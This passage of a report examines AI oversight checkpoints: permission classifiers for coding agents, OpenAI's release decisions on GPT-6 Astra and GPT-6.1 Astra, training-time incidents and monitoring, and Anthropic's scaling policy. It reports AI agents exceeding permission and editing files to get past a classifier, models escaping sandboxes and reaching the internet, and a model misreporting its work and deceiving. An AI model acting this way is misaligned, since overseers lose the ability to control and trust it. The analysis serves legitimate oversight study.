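In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August experiment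 doesn't contradict this, because it measured how testers behaved, not how well a careful reviewer could do.

The classifier did far worse in an independent test that concentrated on unclear permission. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded the user's permission. Some of these got through because the classifier doesn't review edits to project files, and the agent sometimes edited a file to get the same result as a command. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

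Ji and colleagues say that their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They chose difficult tasks and tested an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since strengthened. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier on artificial attacks, misses fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Still, the miss rate depends heavily on which dangers the tester chooses. It was 7%, 11%, 17% and 81% on four sets of cases, and the testers' 13.6% must depend on that choice too. Ji and colleagues didn't give their tasks to human reviewers, so nobody knows whether people would have done better on the ambiguous ones, where knowing what you meant should help.

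### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other main evidence comes from people working on their own projects. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

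This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode. People with sensitive systems may have kept manual approval because mistakes there would do more damage, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if they reviewed well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged a larger share of sessions in one mode, the gap between the modes across all sessions could be larger or smaller than the gap among flagged ones.

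Manual mode also doesn't mean that a person saw every action. Broad rules still apply there, so a user who allows every Python command may never see the one that deletes the data. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions appeared in a prompt, so some of the difference may come from dangerous commands that nobody reviewed rather than from people approving them. This matters little to a company choosing a default, because users with manual approval do write such rules, but it matters a good deal for judging whether people can review commands.

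### What independent researchers have found

People outside the software industry did much better in a different experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven, while 94.1% of the necessary actions went ahead.

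Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, including any recipient or sum of money. The session was also short, and nearly two actions in five were excessive, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Not all the excessive actions were dangerous, either. Most people let the assistant call an airport to confirm a flight, but about four in five refused to let it announce their trip publicly. The study had one author and no formal ethics review, and it used a scripted simulation. Even so, it suggests that people can review single actions when the description is clear and bad requests are common, but programmers at work seldom have either condition.

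In another version, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions automatically and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. Participants approved 46.1% of the excessive actions, blocking slightly fewer of them than people who reviewed everything. This is some evidence that a person with the final say can undo a good automated check. It also suggests that fewer prompts are not enough to make people careful, at least in a session this short.

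A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves as they came up. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions.

Wu and colleagues found a similar lack of scrutiny among developers. Of their 203 respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% compared with 43%), and the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. These are volunteers' accounts of their own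 habits, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate, but they show that people who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its commands without close review.

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users refuse 3% of the agent's individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. The two rates aren't strictly comparable. In Anthropic's documentation, the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", after which the user tells the agent what to change, so many rejections must be requests for revision rather than decisions to stop something harmful. Users also often choose plan mode, and someone who asks for a plan presumably wants to read it.

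Still, a plan is easier to judge than a command. The user mainly has to check whether the agent has understood the task, which the user knows better than anyone. Judging a command can require technical knowledge about a system the user has never looked at. A plan also usually arrives once per task, before there is any work to discard, whereas a command prompt interrupts work already under way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared what different approval screens show and found that plans and previews of file changes carry the most information. Most prompts in commercial products show a single line with the raw command, which carries the least.

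The case for moving the human checkpoint to the plan is therefore fairly good, but it rests on users' engagement with plans. Anthropic hasn't reported a test that plants a dangerous step in a plan and measures how many users notice it. A plan can't list every command the agent will choose, so the user approves some actions unseen. In Claude Code, the first option for accepting a plan normally starts auto mode, which leaves those actions to the classifier. If the user says during planning exactly which files the agent may delete, that could remove some of the ambiguity that the classifier handles badly.

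A person would still need to approve some individual actions, chiefly irreversible ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and argues that someone who receives five requests will read them more carefully than someone who receives 300. Yan's results suggest that the request must also explain the consequences. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Developers who inspected the exact changes to files were also less likely to approve destructive commands. This is only a correlation, but it fits the view that people review better when they can see what will change.

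## OpenAI's release decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI took nearly four weeks to decide that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, was safe to release, whereas the user of a coding agent answers a permission prompt within seconds. It released the model in September 2026 with some functions restricted. Later that month, it applied the same published rules to the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and held it back.

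### What the rules require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk, and the model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat, so the model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

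If OpenAI hasn't specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must halt further development until it has. The published framework, from April 2025, details safeguards only for High models. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical.

As with any release, the Safety Advisory Group only advises, the CEO or a designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also demand reports, but OpenAI doesn't have to wait for the committee before releasing a model.

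A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and to record why it accepts the risk of any model it does deploy and what conditions might invalidate that reasoning. The document also has risk tiers for loss of control, in which a model evades its developer or user, though OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can argue that a model with a dangerous capability is safe to release because the model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developer intends. Deception counts as evidence against alignment but isn't a separate danger category.

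OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Most of the framework dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 text still appears to be the latest published version. In October, OpenAI revised a separate document on how models should behave, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

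OpenAI's practice has changed more than its published rules. In November, OpenAI described the safety reviews it now holds at each stage of a model's life and wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. The 2025 framework has the group review every covered release, so "may" is either loose wording or a weaker rule. OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave the team's work on catastrophic risks to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. The advisory group is separate from that team, but it depends on staff to prepare the evidence it reads.

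### GPT-6 Astra: approval with restrictions

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It set stricter security rules for internal work on the model, paused work that didn't meet them, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent.

Whether this met the framework's requirement to halt depends on when OpenAI had "specified" Critical safeguards. The company could reply that it specified them as it went along and let only compliant work proceed. But it was still setting the standard while the model that had to meet it awaited release. Updating the framework earlier would have avoided this.

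On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

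In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards made the risk low enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

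OpenAI released the model on 3 September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. At first only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber functions, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted these limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

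Under one safeguard, if a monitor pauses a suspicious task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before it continues. People in Yan's simulation approved nearly half of the excessive actions that a model referred to them, so this review may not stop many such actions. For customers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops instead.

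### GPT-6.1 Astra: refusal

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the plan. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

OpenAI's stated reason, given to the Journal by its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short on staying within its authorization and on telling users what work it had done. Jain also said that the model had become less prone to give up on hard tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized behaviour.

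Most of the detail comes from the Journal's report, as retold by the Indian newspaper Mint. In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, and relied on external tools when that was unsafe. It also misreported what it had and hadn't done, and was more deceptive than its predecessor.

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not named the tests, published the scores, or disclosed the threshold for passing or who made the decision. Jain explained the decision, but under the framework it belonged to the CEO or someone the CEO designated. The advisory group's recommendation isn't public either. The same information is missing for GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI did publish several test results for that model.

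OpenAI seems to have delayed the release without setting a date, though some news reports called it scrapped or cancelled. In November OpenAI said it was withholding the model because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

### The five questions

*What could the reviewer see?* For GPT-6 Astra, the evidence of dangerous capability was strong, because a working attack proves that the model can produce one. Evidence that a model will behave well is weaker. If a model makes no attempt in 100 tests, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3%. Mint also reported that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack software suppliers without authorization. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", and both results can be right because they come from different tests. For GPT-6.1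 Astra, OpenAI's leadership presumably saw detailed results, while outsiders have only descriptions.

OpenAI could make time to review GPT-6 Astra, since no rule forced it to meet a launch date, and it had experts attack real software with the model. Outsiders had much less time. Two days before release, they learned both that the model was Critical and that OpenAI considered it safe enough. OpenAI didn't publish the fuller test results until launch.

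*Could the reviewer refuse, and with what consequences?* The CEO could refuse to release either model, but the advisory group could not block them. Delay was expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power for the new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models, and mentions "great cost and delays" to research. OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, wasn't pausing at the time. It maintained that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

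OpenAI could also restrict GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous cyber functions and sell the rest. This was less of an option for GPT-6.1 Astra, because a tendency to exceed instructions can appear in any task, and restricting one group of functions wouldn't remove it.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that its checkpoint isn't a pure rubber stamp. It is harder to establish whether the decision was correct, because the public never used the model and nobody can observe the harm it would have done. Similarly, nobody in Poland could observe how a jobseeker would have fared under another profile. An outside evaluator could still run the same tests on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra and check whether the later model was worse.

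Both approvals and refusals can lend a company legitimacy. OpenAI presented its approval of GPT-6 Astra as meeting its framework. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest, but objects that the company both sets the Critical threshold and judges which models have crossed it. In November, OpenAI cited its refusal to approve GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of its willingness to slow down. A company that has refused once can more easily ask people to trust its later approvals, but people would have better grounds for that trust if they could check why it refused.

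### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

The simplest explanation is that the tests went badly. Jain named specific faults and admitted that the model had improved in another respect, which is more informative than a general appeal to caution. The explanation also fits the framework. GPT-6.1 Astra was probably at least as good at cyberattacks as its predecessor, so a greater tendency to deceive would weaken the argument that OpenAI could release it safely.

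Alternatively, incidents and public pressure may have driven the decision. By late September OpenAI had disclosed several cases of its agents entering outside systems, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) placed the delay in the context of a wider industry push to slow down. OpenAI had also just paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. If the pause covered GPT-6.1 Astra, the company would have had trouble fixing and retesting it in time for October anyway.

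OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, when the Hugging Face break-in was already public and the model had just become the company's first to reach Critical, so pressure alone doesn't explain its decisions on the two models. Their reported test results also differed. But pressure grew during September and may have made OpenAI unwilling to accept results it would have tolerated a few months earlier.

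OpenAI also lost less business by holding the model back than it might have, because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, a flagship that had been on sale for less than four weeks. Any customers willing to use the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol instead would have reduced the loss further. Having other models to sell makes it easier for a company to withhold one because of its test results, though it isn't itself a reason to do so.

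Most plausibly, then, the test results prompted the refusal, and the pressure and the alternatives made it easier to carry through. A single case can't show how much each contributed. The checkpoint would face a harder test if a model had equally poor results but OpenAI had no substitute for it and a rival was about to match it.

Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone debated it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information doesn't indicate how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight and a way to determine how OpenAI had made its decision. He also warned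 that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying fault in place, which matters if OpenAI later releases a corrected version. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield called the decision a small step and argued for enforceable government rules.

### Checkpoints during training

A checkpoint before release can't prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still training or testing it. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking ExploitGym, a test that required them to exploit software flaws. The Next Web reported that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

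OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then considered each type of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

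OpenAI also made pausing the default when staff are unsure. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff therefore need a reason to let the model continue. In the Polish system, accepting the computer's answer was easier because counsellors had to justify disagreeing with it.

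On 20 September, with the new arrangements in place, a research model in training reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. It used a flaw in the settings of the domain name system (DNS), which translates web names into numerical addresses. According to Mint, the monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. If this alarm fell under the 30-minute rule, people took far longer than the rule allows.

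OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Insider reported in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

The Insider also describes Control Room, a system OpenAI built to stop models faster. Before a model produces output, the software that runs it requests permission from Control Room, which refuses if someone has stopped the task. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests. Output ends at most 35 seconds after the decision to intervene. The monitor can now order a stop directly, so the model doesn't have to keep running while staff decide what to do. Faster stopping alone wouldn't have removed the delay on 20 September if staff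 spent most of it making that decision.

Monitoring and fast shutdown take effect once a run has started, whereas the documentation OpenAI called for on 28 September would be required before a frontier run may continue. Ideally it would be a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of model misbehaviour. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration because each increase in capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour. According to The Insider, every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification.

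A safety case could give the reviewer better evidence than test scores, since its writers have to explain why the safeguards should work and what could defeat them. But those writers may be staff who want the run to go ahead. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI reported that it used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (software that isolates a program from the computer it runs on) and new routes to the internet. Attacks like these can expose mistakes that the writers of a safety case missed.

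Outside evaluators may provide a further check. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators investigate and report, while OpenAI still decides whether to continue a run or release a model.

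## Anthropic's restricted releases and its changing pause commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. It still kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, and in November it announced that it had delayed new releases and the training of its next model. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, left most of these decisions to its executives' judgment.

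### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires an internal review before the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft, and other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence. The CEO and the officer receive these criticisms with the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive the criticisms, so they can at least see which objections the two executives overruled.

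At least 200 employees can read the report without redactions. Anthropic has to bring in outside reviewers only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could automate AI research) and the public version leaves out too much for an independent researcher to judge the risk. The Trust can also request an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments will normally arrive after the CEO has approved the report.

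### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. A 2025 version was already somewhat softer. If Anthropic couldn't immediately supply the stronger safeguards a model needed, it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

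Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors instead. As the appendix stood in July, it requires a delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
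- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs.

Neither rule requires a delay if rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. That may well be usual, since Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both rules also cover only highly capable models. A model that helped people make biological weapons but couldn't automate research would trigger neither rule, though Anthropic separately promises to maintain its existing protections against that danger.

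Anthropic used to promise to pause, but pausing is now mostly optional. In April it added a statement that it may pause outside these two situations, and in the July text it says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

The company's main reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic similarly argued in June that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation that is needed. A credible slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop and each to verify that the others had done so, but training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

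This is a reasonable argument against a long pause by one company, but any developer that considers itself the responsible one can use it to justify continuing. Whether the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier depends partly on how safe Anthropic's own models are, which the Risk Report is supposed to establish. The blogger thezvi values these reports because they often reveal things that embarrass the company, but doubts that anyone could write requirements for them that a determined company would find hard to game.

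### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous for the public, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of the company. Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The estimate is his own, but a four-month delay in such a close race is a real sacrifice and evidence against a pure rubber stamp. Anthropic also kept the restriction after version 3.0 removed the general pledge to pause, so a company can refuse a release without a rule requiring it to.

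Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, despite the restricted release. Restricting a model's release keeps unauthorised users out only if its security is good.

Claude Fable 5 launched in June and was then suspended for about 18 days. Anthropic had already approved the release, so the suspension is not evidence that the pre-launch review worked. If Anthropic's own officers ordered it, that would show that the company rechecks its approvals and reverses some of them. If a government ordered it, that would show that an outside body could stop a model Anthropic was willing to sell.

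### The November measures

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it enough to keep it safe. He described several delays at Anthropic, including a six-week delay to pretraining, the first stage of training, on a model that doesn't exist yet. The pause in releases is a separate measure with no fixed end. Some press accounts confused these delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opens by describing the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

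| Measure | What Anthropic put off | What could continue | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Use of models already released | Better misuse classifiers |
| Limited internal use | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Limited use by staff | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next model, from November to January | Smaller-scale research | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress |
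| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to make later models more capable | Safety and security research | 14 days have passed |

Misuse classifiers are programs that detect dangerous requests. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause could be expensive: *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors new models drive its revenue. But updates to Mythos and Fable had continued in recent months, the latest on 9 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Either the pause began after that date, or Anthropic didn't count the updates as new frontier models.

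The pretraining delay is meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also set up restricted computing clusters and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

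Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify any of this, because they never saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The newsletter still accepts that the company probably did change its schedule. Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk. The filing attributed the delay to protecting the weights from theft, while the essay adds alignment as a reason. The filing also complicates Anthropic's case against acting alone. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it as saying that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, yet Anthropic had already chosen a short delay by itself.

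### Formal refusals and executive choices

The pause in general releases comes closest to a refusal at a checkpoint. Anthropic found that its classifiers fell short of a standard it had in mind, and it delayed some launches. The Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve individual releases, so the decision may have gone through that office. But Amodei describes the standard as what the company believes its models require, and outsiders would need a published score and pass mark to check it.

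The pretraining delay looks like an executive choice. Amodei said the company "undertook it proactively", and the policy's two mandatory delays apply only to highly capable models. The 14-day wait is also voluntary, and Lotz (2026) describes it as experimental in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No government is reported to have ordered any of these measures, although they followed months of public pressure over AI models that broke into outside systems.

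At Anthropic, a formal refusal under the policy and a refusal the CEO makes outside it depend on much the same judgment. The CEO has a say in both, and Anthropic weighs risks against benefits in its Risk Report instead of applying a fixed limit.

### When one company writes, applies and changes the rule

The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and approves decisions under it. The CEO also proposes changes and approves Risk Reports. The board provides some separation because it must approve each change after consulting the Trust. But thezvi concludes from the stock-market filing that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. A yearly outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

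Several times, Anthropic has changed a safety requirement around the time it would have applied. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, its fourth safety level, by the time its models reached the third, but it dropped that commitment in March 2025. In May it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without the detailed ASL-4 tests it had once promised, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Also in May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

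Anthropic gave reasons for these changes. For example, it argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from an employee stealing the weights. That may be right. A policy written in 2023 was bound to contain mistakes, and continuing to follow them would not make the company safer. But an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic corrected a mistake or removed a rule because it was an obstacle.

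The threshold for a highly capable model could soon pose this problem again. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI does the research. In July Anthropic specified that a constant or slowing overall pace wouldn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. In November METR, one of the company's outside evaluators, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Tech Trenches.

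That is close to the threshold, but METR measured well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole. METR also compared Anthropic with its own recent past, when AI was already helping, whereas the policy's baseline is progress without much help from AI. Anthropic decides whether these differences matter, and that decision determines whether the stricter rules on outside review and delay can apply.

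A company that can revise its own rule rarely has to break it, so its record of compliance is weak evidence of restraint unless people also look at what it changed and when. Anthropic helps with this by publishing every version with a list of changes. But it can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so critics may have no time to respond. If changes applied only to models whose training had not yet started, the company could still correct mistakes but couldn't relax a requirement for a model it was about to release.

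### Fixed waiting periods

Unlike the other checkpoints, the 14-day wait doesn't require anyone to refuse anything. The model stays out of capability research for two weeks even if everyone at the company wants to use it. This is useful when reviewers are under pressure to approve, or when nobody yet suspects a fault.

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors that then build better ones. Amodei compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait has little effect today because older models can keep helping, so Anthropic loses only the extra help the new model would have given in those two weeks. It would matter much more if AI could do all the work of building a successor quickly. Even if training took no time, a chain of models that each waited 14 days before building the next could produce at most about 26 generations a year.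 The maximum would be six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait, but none of these waits would limit how much each generation improves on the last.

The 14-day wait before Anthropic starts using a model helps only if staff spend it on tests that could reveal the model's faults, such as a tendency to sabotage research or hide its actions, and get the results before the wait ends. Two weeks is short for this. Outside reviewers of a Risk Report get 30 days to comment, and METR's broader review of Anthropic took 11 weeks.

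A fixed wait guarantees time to look for problems, but if the tests find one, somebody must have the power to extend the wait for that model, and must use it. That person faces the same pressures as any other reviewer.

Finally, the restriction has to hold in practice. Safety work is exempt, and Business Today reports that it can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. The exemption makes sense because safety research would otherwise fall behind, but the line between safety and capabilities work is unclear. Anthropic is improving its training data to make its models better aligned, and better data may also make them more capable. Tech Trenches notes Amodei's suggestion that an evaluator could judge such cases, but objects that he doesn't commit Anthropic to logging which jobs used the new model or publishing the log. The exemption also gives the new model access to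 security and alignment work when staff know the least about the model, so the wait can't do much good unless the approval for internal use is sound.

### The proposal for a legal wait and a power to block

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, far longer than Anthropic's. The company may lengthen its own over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes a plan in which a qualified agency could extend the legally required wait. The longer period would give an outside review time to finish. A law would also bind rivals, which would address Anthropic's objection to slowing down alone.

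Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block a frontier model's commercial release, internal use or training if the risk is unacceptable. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. An Associated Press story on the website of Pittsburgh television station WPXI quotes him on blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Johnson reports that Amodei considered limiting the computing power for AI research instead, but preferred blocking models because it gives companies a reason to make them safer.

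This would mean that the developer neither sets the rule nor enforces it. Amodei accepts the case for this, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan makes the regulator a single point of failure, and that large companies would end up writing the rules and shutting out new companies. His first objection applies more to the power to block than to the wait, because a regulator has to recognise a dangerous model to block it, while a legal wait applies whether or not the regulator is competent. His second applies to both, because a wealthy company can absorb a 90-day delay more easily than one trying to catch up. Amodei would, however, limit the law to companies at or near the frontier.

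An earlier draft bill raises doubts about how much government power Anthropic would accept. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October that the company had been promoting a draft under which only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety, but Amodei's essay says states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. He may have changed his mind in six weeks, but the essay cites no bill text or sponsor for the waiting period.

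## How often AI companies have blocked or delayed a release

OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's restrictions on its own models all date from 2026. Developers had release reviews before then, but in several cases the review was rushed or took place after people were already using the model.

### Missing and hurried reviews

#### GPT-4 in India

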